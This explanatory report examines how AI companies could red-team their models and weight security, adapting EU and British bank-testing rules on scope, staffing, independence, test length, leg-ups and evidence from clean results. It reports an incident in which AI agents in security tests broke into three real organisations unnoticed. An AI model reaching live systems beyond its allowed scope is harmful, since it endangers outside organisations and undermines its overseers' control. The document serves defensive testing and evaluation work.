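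Anthropic's bug bounty excludes insiders, deception of staff, physical break-ins and the takeover of other people's accounts. These exclusions are reasonable for a programme open to the public, because no company could supervise hundreds of strangers phoning its employees. They would be harder to defend if the company hired a small, supervised team to run the test. Deceived employees and malicious insiders are among the most common scenarios in tests of British banks, and AI companies also have reason to worry about insiders. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employee has pleaded not guilty.

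A company can't give permission to attack systems that its suppliers own. The ECB recommends writing that permission into suppliers' contracts. Until a supplier agrees, leaving its systems out of the test is defensible, but the testers can still start with the access to the company's systems that an intruder at the supplier would have.

Red teams need the firmest limits in biology. Nobody should grow a dangerous pathogen to check a chatbot's advice, so a company can exclude such laboratory work and accept that it won't learn whether the advice would work. A capability test can use a harmless substitute, as Anthropic's exercise did with viruses that infect only bacteria. Substitutes work less well in a safeguard test, because a filter designed to catch dangerous organisms may correctly allow a question about a harmless one, so the testers have to make the actual forbidden requests. The company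 should let only a few qualified people see the answers and should delete whatever it doesn't need.

Automated testers need more than written limits. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve a flag from another machine in a fictional scenario, Fortune (2026) reports. But an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had not noticed them either until it reviewed its records that month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

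A human tester can read a list of forbidden systems and stay away from them. When the tester is software, the company also needs a technical barrier and someone watching who can stop the test. Anthropic has since decided to block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and to require outside testers to commit to new practices, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A barrier is easier to build around a practice network than around a live one, so a company that lets AI agents attack its live systems, as Cathedral did, needs closer human supervision.

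Other common reasons for excluding a system are weaker. If a system is too fragile to attack, the company can test a copy and record what the copy lacks. If the staff already know a system is insecure, they should repair it or let the testers show what an intruder could do with it. Cost is a legitimate reason to test fewer routes, but the company should drop those that matter least to the chosen attacker rather than those hardest to arrange.

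Whoever approves which attacker the red team imitates should also approve what the red team may not attack, because with enough exclusions the test no longer represents that attacker. If a company chooses a state that wants to steal its model weights, then rules out attacks through suppliers, staff and physical entry, it has not tested its defenses against that state.

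## Staffing the red team and keeping it independent

A company can choose a demanding attacker to imitate, set a wide scope and still get an easy test if the people it hires lack the skills to imitate that attacker. For example, three website specialists asked to act as a foreign intelligence service will mostly stick to attacking websites. Testers may also stop looking a little early if the company paying them wants a good result. The EU's rules for bank tests address both problems.

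### The EU's minimum team

The European Commission sets separate requirements for the testers and for the threat intelligence provider.

| Requirement | Outside testers | Intelligence provider |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | At least 5 years in penetration testing and red teaming | At least 5 years in threat intelligence |
| Other staff | At least two people with 2 years' experience each | At least one person with 2 years' experience |
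| References from earlier assignments | At least five | At least three |
| Employed by the bank? | Sometimes allowed, but outsiders must do at least every third test | Never |

The experience protects the bank as well as the test, since an unskilled tester could accidentally stop payments on a live system. References let the bank ask earlier clients whether the firm did good work, which it can't learn from a CV. A team of at least three testers can more easily cover the skills the Commission asks for, which include developing attack software, deceiving staff, getting into buildings and understanding the bank's business. A lone specialist would probably keep using the same route of attack.

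One firm may supply both the testers and the intelligence analysts, but it has to keep them apart. Otherwise the testers could nudge the analysts towards attackers the testers already know how to imitate, and the intelligence report would be used to justify a convenient attacker. The analysts also can't work for the blue team at the same time, because they would be studying weaknesses in defences they help to run. Because the analysts come from outside the bank, they have less reason to accept its idea of who its enemies are.

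Testers on the bank's own staff know its systems well, but they may have helped build the defences, and they work for the managers whom a successful attack would embarrass. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so a bank can't meet the requirement for external testers by adding one consultant. The rule is still fairly loose, because a bank that tests every three years could go nine years between external tests. The largest banks, classed as "significant institutions", must always use external testers, according to the *DORA* guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

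Internal testers also need the authority's approval, and each must have worked for the bank or its group for the previous 12 months. This prevents the bank from hiring people who couldn't meet the standard for external testers just to run a single test.

Before signing a contract, the bank must send the authority evidence that its chosen providers qualify, and it can't go ahead if the authority disagrees. The Commission allows exceptions when no qualified provider is available, as long as the bank reduces the extra risk and records how. AI companies would probably need that exception often, because few people have spent five years attacking advanced AI models.

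Britain does more of the checking in advance, so a bank can choose from firms that have already passed. The Bank of England requires both providers to be independent companies with CBEST accreditation, and CREST certifies the managers who lead the intelligence work and the simulated attack. But any such system certifies only general competence, and a firm that is excellent at attacking banks may have nobody who could imitate a particular state's attackers.

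### Whom an AI red team needs

For an AI company, the right staff depend even more on the attacker, since some of the attackers are not hackers at all.

| Attacker | People the test needs |
|---|---|
| Extortion gang | Exploit developers, who turn software flaws into working attacks, and fraud specialists who know how criminals get accounts |
| Small group seeking a biological weapon | Testers with about the group's own training, someone skilled at defeating safeguards, and vetted biologists to grade the answers |
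| State that wants the weights | Exploit developers, people who can deceive staff or enter buildings, and machine-learning engineers who know where a company keeps its weights |
| Disloyal employee | Current or former staff who know the internal systems |
| The model itself | Machine-learning engineers who can run it as an attacker and contain it |

Playing an attacker and judging the result take different skills. A biology professor playing a novice will notice mistakes that a real novice would have followed, and will ask better questions. The professor should instead grade the answers for accuracy afterwards, a step that FAR.AI's test left out.

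When staffing a red team, a company is probably most likely to forget fraud specialists. Much misuse begins with a false name, a stolen card or a new account opened after a ban, and an expert on language models may know little about any of these. Machine-learning engineers matter most once the attacker controls a copy of the model, because the team then has to test how well it works without its safeguards.

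Automated attackers such as AISI's can make any of these teams more persistent. But software can't phone a helpdesk posing as a worried colleague unless someone has built it to do so, and a person still has to decide which attacker it should represent.

### Crowds, contractors, employees and governments

Public competitions and bug bounties are good at producing a variety of attacks, so they can simulate a loose market of criminals. But they can't easily simulate an insider or a state, because a company would be reckless to give strangers an employee's password or a list of dangerous biological questions. Participants also join and leave as they like, and how long they stay depends on the prize rather than on a threat model.

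A company can vet contractors and bind them to secrecy, so they can imitate a gang that studies one target for months. Contractors cost more, and like the testers banks hire, they have a reason not to embarrass their client.

In-house teams are the natural choice for playing a disloyal employee. They already know the systems, and they can keep attacking between releases. But they share their colleagues' assumptions. If everyone else in the company believes a tool is harmless, the red team may believe it too. The EU's rule for banks calls for outside testers at every third test in a nine-year cycle. An AI company that relies on its own staff could adapt this rule by bringing in outsiders at every third major model release.

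Government testers can read classified intelligence and may have worked against real state attackers. They are the best available people to play a state attacker, and they don't depend on the companies they test for their next contract. But there are few of them, and their ministers may want good relations with those companies.

### Playing the strongest states

Gekker and colleagues think companies can already buy red teams that can simulate persistent non-state groups (OC3 in RAND's tiers) and some capable state bodies (part of OC4), though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate the best-resourced states (OC5).

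The EU's minimum of three testers for 12 weeks provides 36 person-weeks of work, far less than a capable attacker could put in. A modest OC3 operation, with ten professionals working for three months, would put in about 130. An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, would put in 5,200, and an OC5 operation has ten times as many people working for longer. AI agents could now do part of that work for a red team, but they can't supply the most capable attackers' secret methods or decades of accumulated access.

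Gekker and colleagues therefore propose written specifications for top-tier red teaming, with different requirements for each tier of attacker:

- **Resources.** The specification would state the size and expertise of the team, the length of the test and the budget, including the person-years of elite work, so that a company can't claim to have tested against a state after hiring two people for a fortnight.
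- **Permissions.** Testers could deploy malicious software, deceive staff, test physical security and use real or simulated human spies. Some tests would take place without the security team's knowledge.
- **Starting position.** For OC5, the team would receive insider passwords, entry to buildings, detailed knowledge of the systems and the kind of network access that a secret software flaw might provide.
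- **Repairs.** The company would fix urgent faults within two weeks, for example, and serious ones within four, and then test again.
- **Incentives.** Payment would reward testers for finding more, and an approved list would limit who can do the work.

The third item matters most for simulating a state because it replaces skill that nobody can hire with access that the company can give. The test then shows what happens after a state gets in, which is valuable when the target is a file that nobody can take back once it's stolen. It doesn't show how hard it would be to get in. Having an insider's password also doesn't give a tester the skill to stay unnoticed for a year, so the defenders may catch the simulated state more easily than a real one.

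Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a red-teaming company, and two of them own part of it. The paper's disclosure statement lists this recommendation as one that could expand Irregular's market. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether such interests had influenced the paper. The claim about OC5 partly goes against Irregular's interests, because it implies a limit to what the company can sell, but it also supports buying something more expensive. The arithmetic supports that limit without relying on anyone's word, but it doesn't show how well today's contractors imitate OC4 attackers, and outsiders have little evidence to judge that.

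Cleared government staff could fill part of the gap. A small group might join a contractor's team, or read the secret intelligence and tell the contractor which methods to imitate. Gekker and colleagues suggest using cleared assessors for security audits, though mainly to protect companies' confidential information. But an intelligence agency may refuse to use its best methods against a private company, since the blue team would learn them. Cleared staff can bring a test closer to OC5, but a company should still report that the test only partly covers the strongest states.

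### What the testers are told to do

Two equally skilled teams can find different things if their instructions differ. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found wide variation in what testers received. Some instructions were a single line, while others ran to several hundred words. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals.

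They then ran an experiment with software as the red team. They took five real sets of instructions, written for human testers by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and AISI, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. One model wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five target models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

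Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Success rates were higher with short and long instructions (18.0% and 19.2%) than with medium ones (14.9%). The effect of naming the harm precisely depended on the target. On one well-guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but only about 5% succeeded when the instructions named a narrower harm. A company that tells its testers to pursue the specific catastrophe it fears may therefore get a reassuring result because the model is best at recognising that one.

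Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, but something else in their wording could explain the difference. No people took part as attackers, and human experts might ignore poor instructions. The instructions and the choice of target together explained only about a tenth of the variation in success. But the main patterns appeared again when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

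They conclude that a success rate means nothing without the instructions behind it. That is too strong for large differences, such as the one FAR.AI found between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5, but about right for a gap of three or four points between two companies' results. In a bank test, the testers base their plan on an intelligence report that an authority has approved. In an AI company, the person who writes the instructions may be deciding what kind of attacker the test simulates without anyone noticing, so whoever approves the threat model should also read the instructions.

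### Outsiders inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

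METR's six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment and offices. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*).

OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

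Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access that it calls "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access, but Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be its most capable. OpenAI provides computing and facilities but doesn't pay Transluce, whereas a bank pays its testers.

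In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September.

Transluce and Apollo Research will study whether models deceive or undermine their developers, not whether an outsider could misuse or steal the models, so these assessors are mostly not red teams. Their role is closer to the official who oversees a bank test, but with quite different powers.

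| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | The authority in an EU bank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on the rest | Any information about the test, on request |
| Control of the findings | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing public on internal-only models | Test managers can ask for reports without sensitive details |
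| Who sees them | The public | The public; a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation sees everything | The bank and its supervisors |
| If the company resists | METR can publish its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and the committee, and publish what OpenAI refused | The authority can reject testers and plans, or refuse to recognise the test |

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* adds that the ECB can end a test that breaks the rules and require the bank to repeat it. British firms must generally give their regulator the reports unredacted. So a bank authority has far more power over the company than the AI assessors do, although they can tell the public much more. Publicity puts pressure on a company that wants customers to trust it, but only if the assessors can describe the problem.

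A redacted report can still be useful if it tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Early in 2026, METR assessed four companies' internal use of AI agents, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Including such a statement takes little effort. A ban on discussing whole models is harder to make up for, because readers can't tell whether the missing results would have changed the conclusion.

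Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably make it step aside. Such strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand these models, so competent assessment may require some closeness for now. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an AI company that invited its assessors can decline to invite them again after an unwelcome finding, whereas a bank can't refuse supervision by the ECB.

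A contract could remove some of that freedom, for example by fixing how long the assessors stay and letting them approve the red team's attacker, staff and instructions. Gekker and colleagues go further for security audits and want companies to rotate their assessors, keep auditing separate from paid advice and accept government spot checks. Only the spot checks would be done by someone the company can't dismiss.

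## Deciding how long to attack and what help to give

Even a skilled and independent red team has to stop, usually long before a patient attacker would. Stopping early does little harm to the finding if the team has already broken in, but if it has failed, the company must decide how strongly a few weeks of failure suggest that an attacker with a year would also fail. This applies to attacks on both a model's safeguards and the company's network.

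### How far a clean test reaches

Simple arithmetic can only illustrate the size of the problem, because it assumes that successes arrive at a constant average rate, and in real attacks they don't.

If the rate is *r* successes per hour, a team has a chance of e^(−*rT*) of working *T* hours without one. That chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* hours without a success, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. An equally skilled attacker with *H* hours then has this chance of success at most:

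1 − e^(−3*H*/*T*)

Engineers use the same reasoning to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate of a device that has not failed yet. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the method as well established, with typical uses in mechanical and electrical engineering.

Three testers who work 40 hours a week for twelve weeks put in 1,440 hours. Suppose they never succeed.

| Attacker's effort | Highest chance of success that the test leaves open |
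|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2% |
| 25 hours | 5% |
| 100 hours | 19% |
| 480 hours (one person for twelve weeks) | 63% |
| 1,440 hours (a second team just like the first) | 95% |

These are upper limits, not estimates, so the true chances may be far lower. But in the last row, a clean test can't rule out that an identical team would probably succeed on the next try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the red team had limited access or resources.

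To keep an attacker's chance of success to 5%, a clean test has to last about 58 times as long as the attacker's effort. Few AI tests come near that for any serious attacker. The longest limit that Feffer and colleagues found for human testers was two weeks. If one tester works 80 clean hours in that time, the chance is held to 5% only for an attacker who spends about 80 minutes. Feffer and colleagues note that such limits serve to keep an exercise consistent and fair, which is sensible in a competition but has nothing to do with how long an attacker would keep going. Even 3,000 clean hours, one possible reading of the "thousands of hours" that testers spent on Claude Fable 5, would cover only about 51 hours of an attacker's work.

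For larger attackers, tests on this scale become impractical. The modest criminal-group operation (OC3) described earlier comes to about 5,200 hours. A test 58 times as long would take 300,000 hours and cost £24 million at £80 an hour, roughly what a senior government tester earns. The state operation (OC4), with 100 people working for a year, comes to 208,000 hours. A test 58 times as long would take 12 million hours, or about 5,800 people working for a year, and cost nearly £1 billion. The company would also have replaced the model several times before the test was finished.

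### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats an hour of the testers' work as equal to an hour of the attacker's. If the attacker gets three times as much done in an hour, the 25 hours in the table shrink to about eight. But when AISI's experts find no successful attack, the formula overstates the risk from attackers less skilled than they are.

The constant rate is a worse assumption, because attackers learn. Suppose an attack takes one person 500 hours of study to discover and then nearly always works. Three testers who spend 480 hours each, or 1,440 in total, will never find it, but one attacker working full time for four months will. The time each tester spends on the target matters as well as the total, which is a reason to keep the same testers on a target instead of bringing in new ones every two weeks.

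Hours don't measure the effort behind an automated attack. A hundred copies of an attacking program can do in one day what one copy would do in more than three months. When either side uses automated attacks, the company should count attempts or computing costs instead.

Defenders also change the rate at which attacks succeed. A ban slows the attacker, and a patch can remove a method that was about to work, so a test without bans or patches overstates the danger from a single attacker. But an update can also introduce a new weakness. If it does, earlier hours of testing without a successful attack are weak evidence about the system that customers now use.

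The formula also describes only one attacker, but a popular chatbot may have many. If 100 people each spend 25 hours attacking it, they spend 2,500 hours in total. The clean test of 1,440 hours then does not rule out a chance of more than 99% that at least one of them succeeds, and that person may post the method online for the others.

### Making each hour count for more

A company can also make a clean result more informative by using better attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a failed attack is good evidence of safety only if the attack usually works on unsafe systems and seldom on safe ones.

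Suppose a skilled campaign would beat 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is safe. Now suppose the testers instead use a fixed list of prompts, each of which gets a harmful answer from an unsafe system one time in 1,000 and from a safe system half as often. They would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to have evidence of safety as strong as that one failed campaign. Failure is also weak evidence when the attack beats nearly every system. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, five failures in a row are weaker evidence than the single failure of the first campaign. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.

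Nobody knows the true rates for a particular red team, but a company can learn something about them by having the team attack a weaker system as well. If a team has never broken into anything, its clean result may only show that the team is bad at attacking. FAR.AI's hand-assembled attacks all failed against Fable 5, and many of the same attacks worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes the failure stronger evidence that Fable 5 resists such attacks.

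Better attacks still don't solve the problem of the state, since no commercial team has a top state's skills to begin with.

### Twelve weeks and some help

Bank supervisors require a fairly long attack, though not as long as a real attacker could spend, and let the bank help the testers past obstacles that a real attacker would eventually have overcome.

The European Commission based its twelve-week minimum for the attack on experience with earlier tests. It wanted testers to have enough time to go through every stage of an attack and reach their flags. A bank with a wide scope or many suppliers needs longer. The control team, the intelligence provider, the testers and the test managers have to agree on when the attack ends. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) excludes planning and report writing from the twelve weeks.

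Testers can't spend the whole twelve weeks imitating one attacker, because they have to fit in at least three scenarios. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a guide by mnemonic, a security company that carries out these tests, estimates that testers have four to six weeks per scenario, while an advanced attacker has six months to two years. The guide gives no data to support these estimates. If a test can't otherwise continue, the authority can let the testers and the blue team finish it together, and that time still counts towards the twelve-week minimum even though the test is no longer secret.

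Leg-ups make up part of the difference. Under the European Commission's rules, the control team may give one only when the testers can't advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative. The *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023), which Norway's central bank wrote for tests there, gives three reasons for one: the testers may lack the attacker's time, resources or willingness to behave badly. The help can be information, such as which of thousands of machines runs the payment system; access, such as an ordinary employee's account; or physical assistance, such as a control team member plugging in a device that a criminal would have bribed a cleaner to plant.

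Without limits, a bank could use such help to produce any result it liked, so the authorities restrict it in several ways:

- **The attacker could have got it.** The ECB wants it to be evident that an advanced attacker could have obtained the information with more time and no legal or ethical limits.
- **It leaves the defences on.** Norges Bank doesn't allow a bank to switch off security controls, because the test would no longer reflect how well the bank can defend itself.
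- **It doesn't hand over the goal.** Testers who receive the final flag teach the bank nothing. They may receive a lesser objective along the way if there is still something left to attack.
- **Everyone knows about it in advance, except the blue team.** The test plan lists the possible leg-ups for each attack, who will grant them, by what deadline and how. The control team and the test manager must approve any additions, and the final reports list every leg-up that the testers used.

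The testers should also ask for the least help that will let them continue, which usually means asking for information before access. They normally have to try without help first. In one of mnemonic's tests, the team had to spend a week looking for its target before the bank would identify it. That week gave the blue team a fair chance to notice somebody searching the network.

If deceptive emails fail because staff don't click on them, Norges Bank lets the control team arrange for somebody to click, on the assumption that one employee eventually would. It doesn't allow this leg-up if the bank's software blocked the emails. The distinction is useful because blocked emails show that a defence worked, and the bank should find out how well. The ECB allows leg-ups even after a bank has successfully protected itself, which is reasonable as long as the report credits the defence.

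mnemonic describes a case near the limit of what it would ask for. Its team was imitating a group known for breaking in through a certain kind of internet-facing server, and the bank had only a few of them. After weeks of failure the team asked for information, which led nowhere. The authority then agreed that the control team could give the testers a foothold on a server, and they completed the scenario from there. The test shows nothing about how long the real group would have needed to get that foothold, or whether it would have managed it at all. It does show what the group could have done next.

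### Four leg-ups for AI companies

An AI company can use the same idea. Four leg-ups seem especially useful, and each changes what the company can claim if the attack fails.

| Leg-up | Attacker it represents | What a failed attack then suggests | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the safeguards | A customer who has studied them for months, or who knows a former employee | The safeguards don't depend on secrecy alone | How long it takes to learn how they work |
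| Exemption from bans | A gang with a supply of stolen or rented accounts | The model and its filters hold even when bans don't stop the attacker | How much bans slow an attacker down |
| Insider credentials | A disloyal employee, or a group that has bribed or deceived one | Internal barriers hold against somebody with that login | How hard it is to recruit or deceive staff |
| An assumed unknown software flaw | A state or a very well-funded gang | The defences behind the flawed software hold | How hard it is to find or buy such a flaw |

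A company can also give testers **knowledge of the safeguards**. Norges Bank lets testers learn the name and version of a bank's security software once they have repeatedly failed to evade it. An AI company might similarly tell testers what its filters look for and how many warnings lead to a ban, since a patient customer could work out much of this by trial and error. If the company plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, testers should have it from the first day of testing. Otherwise, they will know less than the public soon will.

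Exempting testers from bans looks like switching off a control, which Norges Bank would forbid. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution. The testers keep their accounts, but the company tells them whenever it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team estimates the penalty by timing how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a tester succeeds after ten hours and six would-be bans, and a new account takes five hours to get, the recorded time is 40 hours. The testers still have a reason to avoid detection, and the company doesn't lose weeks of expert work to a locked account. A covert test with real bans can show whether the penalty is about right.

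If the company gives the testers insider credentials, it should start with a login like a sales assistant's, which represents a much more common attacker than an administrator's does, and grant administrator access only if the testers get stuck. It also has to keep the blue team from learning that the testers were given credentials. Norges Bank warns banks not to create accounts in the testers' real names, because a defender who looks up a new colleague online may discover that the person is a professional red teamer.

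The last leg-up simulates a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. In Norges Bank's example, after the testers have tried several other ways in, the control team lets them run their program on one of the bank's systems as if they had found such a flaw. Gekker and colleagues want similar access for tests that imitate the strongest states. If AI models keep making unknown flaws easier to find, it will soon be reasonable to assume that a criminal gang has one too.

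Other kinds of help would spoil the test. In a safeguard test, the company can't give the testers a working universal jailbreak or turn off the filters. In a security test, it can't give them a login with access to the model's weights.

### The charge of cheating

If a skilled team spends eight weeks trying to get into a network and never does, that is good news about the network's outer defences. A sceptic would therefore be partly right to say that testers who needed help have failed and that the company deserves the credit. The company should report this result separately from whatever happened after the testers received help.

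mnemonic has heard the objection and replies that the purpose of a bank test is to learn as much as possible, not to prove that the testers are world-class. This works well for a bank that wants a list of things to repair. It is less convincing when an AI company wants to tell the public how safe its model weights are.

A better reply is that helping the testers makes a failed attack a more conservative measure of security. Anyone who could both break in and steal the weights could also steal them if given access to the network. So if testers who start inside the network still fail, the upper limit on their chance of success also applies to the whole attack, however good the attacker is at getting in. But if they succeed with this help, the whole attack looks easier than it is.

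Help also lets testers spend their hours on the part of the attack the company needs tested. Suppose a team with 1,440 hours would need 1,000 of them to break in. If it then fails to complete the theft in the remaining 440, the result supports a 5% limit on the chance of theft only for an intruder who has about seven and a half hours inside. If the team starts inside and fails, the same limit applies to an intruder who has about 25 hours. A state might spend a year inside, but the 25-hour result could be enough if the blue team reliably finds and removes intruders within a day, which the same test can measure.

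A company might go further and test each stage of an attack separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such tests prove. The paper is about AI agents that attempt dangerous tasks, but the mathematics also applies to a human attacker. Suppose an attack has four stages that must happen in order, and testers have tried each stage ten times and always failed. The company wants to be 97.5% confident that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing all four.

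How many attempts a clean record covers depends on what an attacker loses by failing. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record is good enough for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single stage as one. If the attacker keeps all earlier progress, it is good enough for only ten. An intruder who has to find a new way in each time the blue team throws them out for a mistake is close to the first case, and a chatbot user who saves every useful answer is close to the second. The same clean record is therefore much weaker evidence about a chatbot's safeguards than about a well-watched network.

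Testing by stages can also underestimate the risk. The calculation assumes that testers start each stage in at least as good a position as a real attacker would, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test itself doesn't check this. A tester who is simply given an employee's password knows little about the office, while a spy who spent six months getting it may know who approves large file transfers and when that person goes on holiday.

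Multiplying the results can also understate how often attackers succeed. Suppose that 10% of attackers know a secret that gets them through both stages of an attack, and that the rest can pass neither. Testing each stage separately with new attackers would show a 10% success rate for each, and multiplying the two would give 1%, although the true figure is 10%. A company that grants the first stage and reports only the success rate for the second would get the correct figure. Companies should therefore be willing to give attackers a head start, but cautious about multiplying the success rates of separate stages.

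### Turning test hours into an attacker's time

The most complete published method for converting a red team's effort into an attacker's costs comes from Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI. They wrote it as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Their attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need a model to answer. Testers then try to get the answers, and the company plots how many each tester has obtained against the hours spent, including the penalties for bans. From these curves it estimates how long an attacker would need for any number of requests. The central step is then a simple addition:

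time needed with safeguards = time needed without them + time spent evading them

Whether the extra time matters depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. In an invented example, ten people a year try to build a weapon. Each needs 100 answers from the model, can use five a day, and has a 10% chance of success after getting them all. Without safeguards this takes 20 days, and six of the ten would persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.6 a year. Now suppose the red team finds that evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes another 60 days. If only one person in 20 would persist for the full 80 days, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year. To find the model's own contribution, the company subtracts the successes that would have happened without any model.

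The method shows why an extra 60 days can matter a lot even though the safeguards are beatable. But its result depends heavily on how long attempts would last, which nobody has measured. If one attempt in five would last 80 days, the expected successes rise fourfold to 0.2, with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a company can choose values that err on the safe side.

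They also sensibly propose to keep testing after release, to make up for the short tests before it. The red team keeps searching for months, follows what appears online, and can buy jailbreaks on the black market as a criminal might. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the company has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with example values, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. But they acknowledge that a month would be far too slow for an attack that needs only a few answers or a few days.

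The method can't simply be extended to stronger attackers, because it needs testers who are more capable on average than the people they represent. Such testers are easy to find for novice attackers, but no one could fill that role for the most capable state attackers.

For automated attacks, *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a simpler measure. It gives the attacking software a fixed number of strategies and a fixed number of messages for each, and records when the first jailbreak occurs. This gives the chance of success within a given limit, which is more useful than a success rate alone because readers can compare the limit with how much a real attacker might try.

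All these conversions depend on an accurate count of effort, and the counts are less precise than they look. In the human tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that block universal jailbreaks, participants reported their own development time. If they remember working twice as many hours as they did, a clean result will seem to cover attackers with twice as much time as it does. The paper's count of attack attempts also excludes anyone whose requests the filters blocked 5% of the time or less, since such people might have joined for reasons other than attacking. A company could avoid some of these problems by logging working time as it happens.

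No comparable method seems to exist for theft of model weights, but the record of leg-ups could provide a crude one. mnemonic already notes what each leg-up compensates for. A company could also estimate how long the attacker would have needed to get the same thing, or what it would have cost to buy. For example, suppose a twelve-week test included one leg-up that saved three to nine months of study and another that replaced buying a software flaw. The test would then represent an attacker with roughly six months to a year and enough money to buy the flaw. These estimates would be expert guesses, so the company should give them as ranges and let someone outside the company challenge them.

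### Time and help for three attackers

The model in the earlier example faced three attackers: an extortion gang, a small group with a trained biologist, and a state that wants the weights.

Twelve weeks with the same few testers is a reasonable start for imitating the gang. The testers can begin with ordinary accounts, take a time penalty for each ban, and be told how the safeguards work if they have made no progress after two or three weeks. The biological group has a year, and the company probably won't delay a release that long, so the testers imitating that group should know how the safeguards work from the first day and keep attacking after the launch.

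The company can't run a test for as long as a state could keep attacking, so it should spend most of that test on what happens inside the network. One team could start with an ordinary employee's login and later receive the kind of access that an unknown software flaw would give. At least one scenario should still begin outside the network with no help, so that the blue team has a chance to detect the initial break-in.

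## Setting elicitation effort for capability tests

An attacker with a year and an unrestricted model still has to get good work out of the model. A model given one try, a vague instruction and a small computing budget may fail at a task it would complete with ten tries and better software.

METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) tells testers to read the failed runs and separate real failures from spurious ones. A failure is real if the model can't work out what to do next. Refusals, mishandled tools and stopping too early count as spurious, because an attacker could probably fix them with modest effort. Models have since begun to build and repair their own tools, so testers have fewer such faults to fix by hand. METR's outline for company safety frameworks (2025) still applies the principle, calling for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins".

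### Seven levers

The costs below are rough, and those without a named test behind them are guesses.

| Lever | What the attacker does | Who could do it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Rewrites the instructions and adds examples | Anyone | A few hours |
| Attempts | Repeats the task and keeps the best result | Anyone who can pay and can recognise a success | The price of one run, times the number of runs |
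| Tools and agent software | Connects the model to a browser, a programming environment or hacking programs | Anyone, with free software; a programmer can adapt it | From nothing to some weeks of skilled work |
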